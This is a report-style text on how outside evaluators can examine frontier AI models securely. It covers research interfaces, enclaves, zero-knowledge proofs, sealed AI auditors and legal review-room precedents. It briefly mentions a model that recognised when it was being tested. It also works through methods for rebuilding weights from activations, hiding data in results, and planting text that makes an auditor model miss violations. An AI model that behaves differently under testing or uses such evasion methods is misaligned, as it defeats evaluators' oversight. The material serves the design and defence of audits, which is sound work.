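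*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 study of the French video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers wanted to know whether its recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They wrote their analysis using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed it and ran it on the real data. The results showed that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. Because the researchers never saw the underlying data, both sides avoided a long legal review.

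The method also works on material other than the model itself, such as training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes an evaluator who analysed a developer's private training data without being able to read it. EleutherAI, a research organisation, explains that such an analysis can show how much dangerous knowledge a model had the chance to learn. Researchers could not determine this directly through a research interface to the model alone.

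The flexible query interface in principle allows any analysis that someone can write as a program, but it is poorly suited to exploration. Researchers can use a mock model to check that the code for a probe runs, but its activations are meaningless, so they can find out that they chose the wrong layer only from the real run. Every correction then requires another submission and another review. The company also reads the code and could learn from it what the evaluator is looking for. Protected hardware can keep at least the test questions from the company.

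A mock model that copies the real one's structure exactly gives away the number of layers and the hidden size. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, write that even the size of the weights or of the code that serves the model can be highly sensitive. A company could supply a mock model with different dimensions and require researchers to write code that works at any size.

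### Rebuilding weights from internal signals

All these designs keep the weights on the company's servers. Casper and colleagues called this neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent reconstruction. A small subset of the weights, such as the single layer recovered in 2024, is of little use to a thief, but internal signals can reveal weights that never left the servers.

The four-token model from the discussion of public APIs shows how. Its scores alone did not reveal W, the matrix in its last layer, but they do once an interface also returns the hidden vectors. Prompt A had the hidden vector (2, 1) and a third score of 3, and prompt B had (1, 3) and a third score of 4. If the third row of W is (a, b), then:

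2a + b = 3

a + 3b = 4

The only solution is a = 1, b = 1, which is the true row. The same two prompts give the other three rows. For a real matrix with 8,192 inputs, someone would need 8,192 independent activation vectors. Each token supplies one, so a text of about 6,000 words could be enough.

Other signals reveal the weights more directly. A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly, and researchers use gradients to find inputs that make a model fail. The third score is h₁ + h₂, so its gradient with respect to the hidden vector is (1, 1), which is again the third row of W. A researcher who can set activations can find the weights without gradients, because setting the hidden vector to (1, 0) makes the scores equal to the first column of W.

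*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report for the British defence institute RUSI, treats reading a model's internals and changing them as separate types of access. The example suggests that a company should also consider what the two allow in combination, and what one researcher has received over many requests. A request for hidden vectors and another for scores may each look harmless on their own. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected and what they did, which a company could use to spot such combinations.

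A whole layer is harder to reconstruct than a single matrix. It contains steps that aren't simple multiplications, so an outsider who sees only its inputs and outputs can't solve for its weights with simple algebra, though they could train an imitation on those inputs and outputs. An interface can also withhold either the input or the output of each matrix, and can compute gradients on the server without releasing them.

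### What a limit on exported data protects

Reconstruction has a further weakness as a method of theft, which is the amount of data it needs. Someone who rebuilds a matrix from returned signals must receive roughly as many bytes as the matrix contains, and often more. A limit on exported data therefore slows down reconstruction as well as direct copying. The time needed to extract a full copy is:

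days = (number of weights × bytes per weight) / bytes allowed per day

A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If someone could copy 100 megabytes a day, copying the whole model would take 10¹² / 10⁸ = 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

A thief could halve the time to about 14 years by storing each weight in half a byte, though this would lower the model's quality somewhat. Ten accounts that pool their allowances could finish a full-quality copy in less than three years, so the company should cap the total for all outside researchers as well as the amount for each. The limit also fails if someone finds a route out of the server that bypasses it.

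Most research fits within such a limit. A hundred megabytes holds about 6,100 activation vectors of the size assumed above, enough to export three for each of the 2,000 prompts in the probe experiment. Exporting the activations for every token would use up the allowance after 12 prompts of 500 tokens, which is a good reason to train the probe on the server.

The same limit does almost nothing to protect ideas. A description of a model's architecture or training recipe fits in a few kilobytes, and four kilobytes is 1/25,000 of the daily allowance. A limit low enough to block that description would also block the researcher's own report, which is longer.

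A researcher could also hide secret facts in results that look legitimate. A single number with 15 decimal places can hold about six bytes, enough for the model's hidden size and number of layers. Rounding leaves less room, but 14 yes-or-no results could still encode a hidden size of 8,192 in binary. Automatically counting bytes won't catch this, so someone has to read the code that produced the results.

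A size limit protects text less well than weights but better than ideas. At about four bytes per token, a limit of 100 megabytes a day allows 25 million tokens a day, or a billion in 40 days. If the tokens are raw reasoning text, a rival could use them to train a competing model, as with the distillation campaigns that ran through ordinary accounts. A company that shares such text needs a separate, much lower limit for it.

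Hurel and colleagues distinguish model theft, in which someone gets a working copy, from capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model. An export limit is a strong defence against the theft of weights but does little to prevent capability reconstruction. The interface helps prevent reconstruction mainly by not including information about training. The weights don't contain a written training recipe, so a researcher who has only the interface can't simply look it up. If the company also shares documents or lets the researcher talk to staff, the researcher can learn the recipe and remember it, and no software can measure how much they remember.

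### What people had built by 2026

The analysis now works on very large models. *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds hooks to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Researchers used it to test three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, in under four and a half minutes on 16 processors. This matters because some behaviour doesn't appear in small models. An earlier study found signs that Kimi K2.5 recognised when it was being tested, but did not find them in smaller models.

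*vLLM-Lens* reads and steers only the residual stream. Other open tools cover more. *vLLM Hook*, for example, also covers attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one token to others. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart to NDIF that uses the same NNsight software.

Hooks slow a model down, but the delay is tolerable for a probe experiment that runs for minutes. In a batch of 1,000 answers, vLLM was about 20% slower with vLLM-Lens than without it. McCann-Sayles and Verma report a bigger slowdown in another test, from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds for the same job. The processor normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions, but hooks don't run during a replay, so the tool turned the recording off. Large batches probably spread the added time over more work.

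These tools don't protect secrets by themselves. vLLM-Lens returns the raw activations to whoever asked for them, so a company would have to add its own checks. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a standard interface that would supply internal signals without the raw weights and control what information leaves. It describes this layer as a concrete design that still has to be built and tested. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, then tried such an arrangement on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the protected servers, report that Pour Demain ran vLLM-Lens on them and demonstrated a layer of access controls. The wider design lets researchers read activations, steer the model, compute input gradients, and trace which specialised parts of the network handle each token.

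GLM-5.1's weights are public, as are those of the models on NDIF. These systems show that researchers can run the analyses at full scale through an interface. But nobody had much reason to attack them for weights that anyone can download, so they provide little evidence of how well the controls would hold against a rival or a hostile state. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a proprietary Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions. The pilot used PySyft, OpenMined's software for flexible queries, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. It was designed to hide the questions from the model's owner and the model from the evaluators, who did not need to study its internals.

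### Who decides on an unforeseen question

The company that builds an interface also decides what evaluators can ask. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study published on the UK government's website, objects that a company could support only the audits it finds acceptable and refuse others on grounds of cost. That reason might be honest, since adding functions costs money, but an evaluator who finds something odd halfway through a test would still be unable to investigate it.

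Flexible queries address the complaint about cost because the researcher writes the code, but the company can still refuse them. Beers and Toner acknowledge that in every deployment up to early 2025, the owner could approve or reject each question. They suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research, and give the example of a proposed American law that would require social media companies to open internal data to projects vetted by the National Science Foundation.

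Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to requests it considers dangerous, with an adjudicator ruling on each objection. A request would go ahead unless the developer made a case against it, which reverses the usual arrangement. An adjudicator also suits the reconstruction problem, where the danger often lies in one specific combination of signals, because the adjudicator could allow an analysis but restrict its output.

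The adjudicator would need enough technical knowledge to recognise such a combination, and would have to see some of the company's secrets to judge the objection. Rulings would also have to be quick. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, so a ruling that took three working days would have used up more than half of their time. The two sides could save time by agreeing in advance on classes of request that need no ruling, such as probes that return only scores. For work too exploratory to divide into separate requests, Casper and colleagues favour full access at a secure site, where researchers can look at the model's internals directly and change course.

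## Can secure hardware and cryptography replace trust in the researcher?

When an interface runs research requests on the company's servers, each side has to trust the other. The evaluator can't tell whether the servers ran the real model or a better-behaved version, and the company can read the evaluator's questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for evaluators, it is hard to trust the independence or results of their work. Running the test on the evaluator's machines would protect the questions, but the company would then have to hand over the model's weights and trust the evaluator to guard them.

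Confidential computing is meant to remove this choice. A program runs in a protected area of hardware, called an enclave, whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The technology predates its use in AI evaluation, and OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* dates the first commercial products to 2004. AI companies also have their own reasons to install it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* names the security of model weights as one of the two main reasons. An evaluator might therefore be able to use a system that a company has already built for another purpose.

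### How a sealed test works

The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on Google DeepMind's pilot of August 2026, builds on this in roughly the following steps:

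1. The company and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them starts an enclave, usually at a cloud provider. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.
2. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. As the software loads, each layer takes a fingerprint of the next one before starting it. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the software.
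4. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints. This is attestation, a signed statement from the hardware saying exactly which software is running.
5. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the ones they expect.
6. The company sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator sends its encrypted test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
7. Each side approves the code that will run. The enclave runs it, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

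A common way to combine the fingerprints in step 3 is to include the previous value in each new one, where H is the hash function:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, layer i)

If someone replaces the operating system with an altered copy, its value and every later value change, so the last one no longer matches the expected one.

Step 5 needs extra precautions. The evaluator sends a random number that the report must contain, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also includes a public key that the enclave has just created. Data encrypted with that key can be opened only inside that enclave, so another machine with a valid report cannot read it. The fingerprint proves only that some fixed software is running. To learn which software, someone has to rebuild it from its published source code and get the same fingerprint. Others can do this on the evaluator's behalf, and one honest person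 who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

Approving the code in step 7 is difficult because the code can be secret too. A company's code for running its model reveals the architecture, and an evaluator's code may reveal its scoring method. *Double Blind Evals* proposes that each side black out the sensitive lines, while a program confirms that the hidden lines call only functions from an approved list. For example, a hidden line could multiply two matrices but not open a network connection.

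How well these methods protect a company from a dishonest researcher depends on what the two sides agree to release. A perfectly secure enclave can limit the researcher to a benchmark score, but it will also release the material for reconstructing the model's weights if the agreement covers every activation. People still have to set an export limit, like the one calculated earlier, before the hardware can enforce it.

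### Trials with real models

OpenMined ran an early trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them. According to Beers and Toner, the evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in the enclave, and it showed that a government body and an AI company could jointly control a test. But the test used only GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published in 2019, and five rows of the institute's data, so neither side put a valuable secret at risk.

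*Attestable Audits* (2025) ran standard safety benchmarks inside enclaves on a more recent model, Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights were also public.

Google DeepMind's pilot was the first to run other organisations' confidential tests on a proprietary model of this class. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on one NVIDIA H100 processor. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts that the industry group MLCommons had held in reserve and that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. OpenMined reports that the enclave hid both the prompts and the model's responses from Google. *Double Blind Evals* cites NVIDIA's general figure for the chip, a loss of computing speed below 5%, and reports that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

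*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges that the pilot fell short of the full scheme in three ways. Gemini's code used proprietary functions that the team could not replace in time, so the evaluators could not inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation reports. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement.

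All three gaps weaken the evaluators' protection from Google, but they hardly affect Google's protection from the evaluators, because the weights stayed in Google's cloud and AVERI received text, as an ordinary customer would. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) point out in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such tests had previously been protected by contracts and promises not to log prompts. The enclave made the evaluators less dependent on those promises, but they still had to rely on Google.

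### A design for deeper access

Black-box tests are the easy case, since little besides text has to leave the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, deals with evaluators who need a model's internal signals, for example to look for suppressed abilities or for hazardous knowledge that the developer failed to remove. Its design has three parts:

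- **Confidential computing** holds the weights in an enclave, and attestation shows both sides what is running there.
- **A standard interface**, the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, offers analytical signals without revealing the raw weights. An evaluator would not need new tools for each company.
- **Governed export** checks and limits everything that leaves, to put a bound on how much of the model anyone could extract.

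For a probe request like the one described earlier, the enclave would run the model on the prompts, the interface would supply activations to the probe, and the export stage would release the scores but not the activations.

The paper sets out a formal threat model, which specifies who might attack the system and what they could do, and analyses the remaining risks. It also describes three ways of deploying the system that distribute trust differently, in the hope that more companies will find one acceptable. It concludes that confidential computing is ready for production. But its central security claim, a limit on how much can be extracted, depends on the interface and the export stage, which nobody has yet seriously tried to attack.

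A secure enclave can persuade a company to give researchers access if its real concern is protecting trade secrets, but a company that fears embarrassing findings has no more reason to allow access through an enclave than in its offices.

Pour Demain's white paper describes a very similar architecture, and its separate technical brief covers the GLM-5.1 trial mentioned earlier. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe both documents on the website of Tinfoil, which sells the protected servers used in the trial. Alejandro Tlaie Boria, Farrell's co-author in 2025, led the work at Pour Demain, and OpenMined says he has run its AI audit work since September 2026. The field is small, and the people who propose these systems often build, sell or test them too.

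The brief does answer a practical question, which is how much an enclave slows down the analysis of a large model. On GLM-5.1, spread over eight processors, protection added 6.7% to the running time in normal use and 33.4% with vLLM-Lens attached. As recently as 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had reported that NVIDIA's protected mode worked only with a single processor. The test that McCann-Sayles and Verma used to measure the slowdown from hooks also ran with protection on, and the timings show where the extra delay comes from:

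| How the model ran | Protection off | Protection on | Added by protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Recorded instructions turned off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| With vLLM-Lens hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The graphics processor works at full speed inside an enclave, but encryption slows its communication with the main processor. The two rarely communicate while the graphics processor replays recorded instructions. With the recording off, as vLLM-Lens requires, the main processor has to send each instruction separately over the encrypted link. The time rises almost fivefold from the top left of the table to the bottom right. That would be too slow for a commercial service, but an evaluator can tolerate it, and keeping the recording for layers without hooks would recover some of the time.

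### Proofs instead of protected chips

Cryptography offers assurance that doesn't depend on a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a stated model gave a certain result without revealing the model. The company publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the company to one exact set of weights. It then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights gave that result. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof.

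It may seem that checking a calculation must take as long as doing it, but it doesn't. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose a server says that A × B = C, with

A = (1, 2; 3, 4), B = (2, 0; 1, 5), C = (4, 10; 10, 20)

where the semicolon separates the rows. Once the server has committed to C, the checker picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Here Br = (2, 11), and both A(Br) and Cr come to (24, 50). Had the server changed the last entry of C to 21, Cr would have been (24, 52) and the checker would have caught it. For matrices with n rows and columns, the usual way of multiplying takes about n³ steps and this check about n². If the checker picks from two billion possible numbers, a false answer survives one check with a probability of at most one in two billion.

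The checker in this example sees A, which a company would want to hide. Zero-knowledge systems apply related checks to committed numbers and mix in randomness, so the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

Until recently this was practical only for small models. zkLLM, a 2024 system, proved answers from models of up to 13 billion weights and took up to 15 minutes for each. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which a team there built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes the other.

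| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them used for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time on one processor | Under 4 minutes for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for one request of 4,096 tokens |
| Processor time compared with just running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
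| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and then covers about 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). FlashProve works best in bulk. A single request of 1,024 tokens would take about a minute at the speed given in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

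Overheads like these rule out proving every reply to every customer, but an audit needs far fewer proofs. FlashProve could prove 1,000 test requests of 1,024 tokens in about two and a half hours on one processor. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, or $64 for a thousand. The length limits are a bigger obstacle than the overhead, because a test in which a model works as an agent for hours can easily run past 16,384 tokens.

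A proof can also leak a model's weights without containing them. Each Sable proof reveals a few numbers calculated from the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. He therefore recommends Sable only for models with public weights. FlashProve avoids this leak. Its team proved this in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but does not guarantee that the running code matches the version it proved.

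Both systems' proofs apply to a version of the model rewritten in whole numbers, rather than to the product itself, because ordinary processors round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's first choice of token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A rare failure might occur in one version and not in the other, so the company would have to sell the whole-number version for the proof to cover its product. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single token that follows a given text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but to a looser standard.

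For an outside researcher, a zero-knowledge proof amounts to black-box access with a guarantee that the answers came from the model the company committed to. The company sees the questions because it has to run the prover, and the researcher gets no activations. The same method could in principle prove a probe's scores, but FlashProve and Sable prove only the model's output.

### An AI auditor that reports only a verdict

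Neither enclaves nor proofs help much when the evaluator needs to read something, such as training logs or internal emails, because a person who reads them can remember them. One proposal is to let a language model do the reading inside an enclave. The company and the evaluator sign a plan that specifies the model, its instructions and the permitted answers. The company then sends in its files, and only a verdict comes out. A regulator could ask, for example, whether a company had trained a model on that model's written reasoning, without any outsider seeing the training code. A small open-source prototype already runs such plans in protected hardware.

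The verdict itself could leak a secret. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so at one answer a week, sending out a four-kilobyte training recipe would take more than 600 years. But one bit is enough to reveal some secrets. Suppose the evaluator supplies a closed model and has secretly trained it to raise a false alarm whenever the files mention a certain unpublished technique. The company would get the false alarm overturned on appeal, but the evaluator would have learned that the company uses the technique.

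The two sides could require a majority verdict from five models built by five different auditors, so that three auditors would have to conspire to rig the result. Or they could use an open model that both can inspect, but the company can then experiment on a private copy until it finds a sentence that makes the model fail to flag a violation, and plant that sentence in its files.

The model will also make mistakes. A wrongly accused company could send more evidence into the enclave and ask for a new verdict. The enclave could publish a record of every failed appeal to stop a guilty company from rewording its evidence until an appeal succeeds.

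Doctored files are harder to deal with. The enclave can show that the agreed model read the files it received, but not that the files were genuine or complete. An evaluator would have to go into the company, connect the enclave to the systems that produce the logs, and return periodically to check the connection. They would need wide access to the company's code and data, which the sealed auditor was supposed to make unnecessary. The evaluator would also have to know what to ask, but once someone has found the right question, the enclave could run it every week without anyone reading the files again.

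### Attacks on the machine and its software

Memory encryption is meant to stop a cloud provider's staff from reading what an enclave holds. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks that defeated it on widely used server chips. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 each for WireTap and TEE.fail. TEE.fail worked on recent Intel and AMD processors and extracted keys used for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can forge a genuine-looking report for a machine that has no protection. The stolen keys also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics processors.

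These attacks require physical access to the server, so a data centre technician or the machine's owner could carry them out, but a remote customer couldn't. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to prevent physical attacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that NVIDIA's protected mode is not designed to resist advanced physical attacks either, and casts doubt on whether existing hardware is secure enough for checks between rival states.

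The risk these attacks pose to an audit depends on where the machine is. If it is in the company's own data centre, outside researchers never touch it, so the attacks add almost nothing to the risk of losing the weights. The evaluator bears the risk instead, because the company's staff could read the test or forge the report. If the machine is in the evaluator's office, anyone there with $1,000 and enough skill could steal the weights. A company that cares about its secrets will therefore keep the machine, or put it with a cloud provider that both sides trust to guard the building.

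Attackers have also got in through software. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes breaches in November 2026 at two companies that sell AI services on protected hardware. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the attacker exploited a fault in software inside the enclave. Volunteers who had been reviewing NEAR AI's software for months had noticed part of the weakness but missed the steps the attacker used.

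Attestation would not have prevented the breach at NEAR AI, because it identifies the software without showing that the software is safe. A research enclave is at greater risk because it accepts code from outsiders by design. Every hook and analysis tool adds software that a researcher, or someone with a researcher's stolen password, might exploit to escape the enclave.

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications. It finds confidential computing valuable as one defence among several, but not enough to secure a whole system by itself. The technology is still useful to a company that keeps the machine on its own premises. A fixed test with a small, agreed result requires very little trust in the researcher, and the company's ordinary defences remain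 in place if the enclave fails.

### Whether it was the right model

Even a flawless enclave or proof cannot show that the model tested is the one the company sells. It can show that a model with a certain fingerprint produced a certain result, but the company chooses which model to load and could choose a safer one.

For a released model, a partial remedy is for the company to publish the fingerprint and prove to customers that the same weights are answering them. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes this as technically feasible and commercially useful, since it would show whether an audited model is still the one in service. The same check would also help developers, because it can reveal tampering by their own staff. The fingerprint would have to cover the system prompt and safety filters as well as the weights, or the company could change the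 product's behaviour without changing the fingerprint.

Internal models have no customers who could compare them with the model in the enclave. To confirm that the enclave holds the model a company's engineers use every day, someone has to examine those engineers' systems. Training data poses the same difficulty. A fingerprint can show that a dataset has not changed since the company took the fingerprint, but not that the company trained its model on that dataset and nothing else.

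## How well do guarded rooms and on-site inspections protect secrets?

No enclave or proof can show that the model under test is the one a company's engineers use every day. Someone has to visit the company to check, and a visitor may see much more than a test result. Telecoms suppliers, software firms, statistics offices and chemical plants have let outsiders examine confidential material under guard for years, in some cases decades. Their experience is fairly good evidence of what reviewers can find under such conditions, but much weaker evidence of how often secrets get out.

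### Inside a source-code review room

Source code is the human-readable text of a program, and many software companies treat it as their most valuable trade secret. When one company sues another over a patent, its experts may need to read the other side's code. American courts have developed a routine for this. The steps below largely follow a model order that the federal court for Northern California publishes for patent cases, with some stricter terms that parties often add:

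1. The side that wants to read the code names its expert. The owner can object, for example because the expert works for a competitor.
2. The owner puts the code on a computer with no connection to the internet or to any other machine, in a locked room, often at its lawyers' office.
3. The expert leaves phones, cameras and storage devices outside and signs a log.
4. The expert reads and searches the code. The owner may post someone to watch, but only to make sure that nobody copies it.
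5. The expert can take notes but can't transcribe the code. Under stricter terms, the owner checks the notes before they leave the room.
6. The expert asks for printouts of the passages needed in court. Many orders cap the total number of pages and the number in a row. The expert's side keeps the printouts locked up and records who reads them.

A guarded room is very good at preventing bulk copying. Someone who takes notes at 30 words a minute for eight hours writes 14,400 words, or about 86 kilobytes. At that daily rate, copying a one-terabyte set of model weights would take more than 30,000 years. But copying a four-kilobyte description of a training recipe would take less than half an hour, and a good engineer could remember the main points without writing anything down.

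Courts have separate rules for what people remember from the material they read. The Northern California order bars people who have read the other side's sensitive technical material from helping to draft patent claims in the same field until two years after the case ends. A judge can enforce this by looking at who worked on a patent application, but nobody can check what an expert tells colleagues privately.

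### The centre that read Huawei's code

In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. British network operators were buying Huawei's equipment, and the government wanted specialists to look for weaknesses in it. Huawei owned and paid for the centre and employed its staff, who the government required to hold the clearance that members of the intelligence services need. Recruits worked under escort until they got it, typically for six months. In 2020 Oliver Dowden, then culture secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the centre was part of Huawei to protect the company's intellectual property, Verdict reported.

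Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had objected to this arrangement in 2013. It called the centre "self-policing" and wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the staff, according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”*. The committee also complained, as quoted in the government's reply (UK Government, 2013), that the centre was only then approaching full functionality, more than seven years after the operator BT had awarded Huawei a contract.

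*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a UK Government review by the National Security Adviser, left the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone who wasn't an employee. The review instead gave GCHQ the lead in senior appointments and proposed an oversight board chaired by a GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

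In 2018 the 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and issues to British operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. Many were basic errors, such as default passwords. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had planted the defects. In 2019 the centre found a vulnerability "of national significance", which Huawei fixed before anyone could exploit it, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*.

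The HCSEC Oversight Board published detailed criticism of Huawei's engineering in 2019, and its members, including Huawei's executives, agreed unanimously that the report needed no confidential annex. Huawei was slow to fix the problems, and in 2018 it had made no material progress on the issues in the previous year's report. By 2020 it was repairing every vulnerability that the centre reported, but the board's *Annual Report 2021* still found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

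The centre also ran into the problem that limits sealed AI tests, because reading a program's source code doesn't show that the equipment in the network runs that program. To check, the staff had to build the program from the source themselves and compare it with the version Huawei shipped. In 2018 Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this to work at any useful scale. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, eight product builds passed. An AI evaluator on a four-week visit would need the company's records to be in much better order already.

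The *Annual Report 2021* mentions no leak of Huawei's code. Huawei's security teams approved the centre's new building in 2018 as fit to hold all of the company's source code. One recruit who failed the clearance had to leave, but had worked under supervision until then. These are good signs, but the published audits add little evidence. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could work independently of Huawei. For 2020 the board agreed that the audit would not cover physical access to the building or access to its computers, the controls that matter most for leaks.

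The government has since closed the oversight board and replaced it with what it calls stronger departmental arrangements, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

### What a court-ordered review allows

In criminal cases, the argument is often about what the expert can do in the room. In 2017 police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting. Some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors turned to TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed sample points to a particular person. It linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers wanted an expert to examine the source code, which the program's maker, Cybergenetics, considered a trade secret. The Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) describes the terms that each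 side proposed:

| | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Isolated, accepts no storage devices | Isolated, supplied by Cybergenetics |
| Tools | No phones or tablets, and no way to run the code | Any necessary software |
| Notes | By hand, and surrendered to the company | Notes, plus code extracts and screenshots for the expert's report |
| Supervision | A company representative and constant video | No equivalent term described |
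| Penalty for a breach | Automatic fine of $1 million and liability for all consequences | Civil and criminal sanctions |

Both sides accepted an isolated computer and wanted to exclude anyone who worked for a competitor. They disagreed about whether the expert could do a proper job. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, said that a rigorous inspection required running the code, and that without email he couldn't consult specialists in biology or statistics. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, argued against disclosure, saying that the program had about 170,000 lines and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish. His estimate also shows why an expert would want more than pen and paper to inspect the code.

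Cybergenetics later agreed to let the expert keep the notes but held to most of its other terms, and the trial judge refused the defence's request. In February 2021 the appeals court reversed that decision and ordered access under a suitable protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it.

The court relied partly on what earlier reviews had found. Adams had examined FST, a DNA program used in New York, and found that its code didn't follow the method its validation studies had tested. A review of the Alcotest breathalyser's code in New Jersey had found two errors that affected results. The court's third example, which is disputed, was that analysts had found errors in STRmix, a rival of TrueAllele, after courts forced STRmix's makers to reveal the code. STRmix (2021) replied that several briefs in the case had made incorrect statements about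 its software. In a later case, the State of New Jersey accused a defence expert of misleading the court into thinking that code review had exposed catastrophic errors in STRmix.

Later that month the federal court for the Western District of Pennsylvania (2021) found the New Jersey reasoning persuasive in another TrueAllele case. Most courts have ruled differently. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code*, the company's own list of rulings, covers 24 state cases up to February 2026. The last court order listed is a protective order for the code in only two of them, including Pickett's. In many of the others the court denied access outright.

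### A breach outside the room

Protective orders can also fail in an ordinary office. During the patent dispute between Apple and Samsung, Apple had to give Samsung's outside lawyers the confidential terms of its licence with Nokia, which Samsung itself was not allowed to see. According to the ABA Journal, a junior lawyer working late at Quinn Emanuel, Samsung's law firm, in late March 2012 failed to black out all the terms in an expert's report. Fortune's *Samsung faces sanctions over latest dirty trick in Apple case* (2013) describes how the report went to Samsung, where at least 50 employees could open it on a file server, and how its contents reached a licensing executive.

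The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, had by its own account known about the breach since December 2012. A senior lawyer asked a Samsung employee to delete the email and did nothing more to contain the damage, according to court findings quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Confidential Information*. Nokia learned of the breach from Samsung in June 2013. Paul Melin, Nokia's chief intellectual property officer, swore that Samsung's executive had recited the terms to him during a negotiation and told him that "all information leaks", as the court recorded in *Apple Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co. Ltd* (2014). Quinn Emanuel did not notify Nokia until July, more than two weeks after Nokia went to court, according to a later order in *Apple v. Samsung* (2015).

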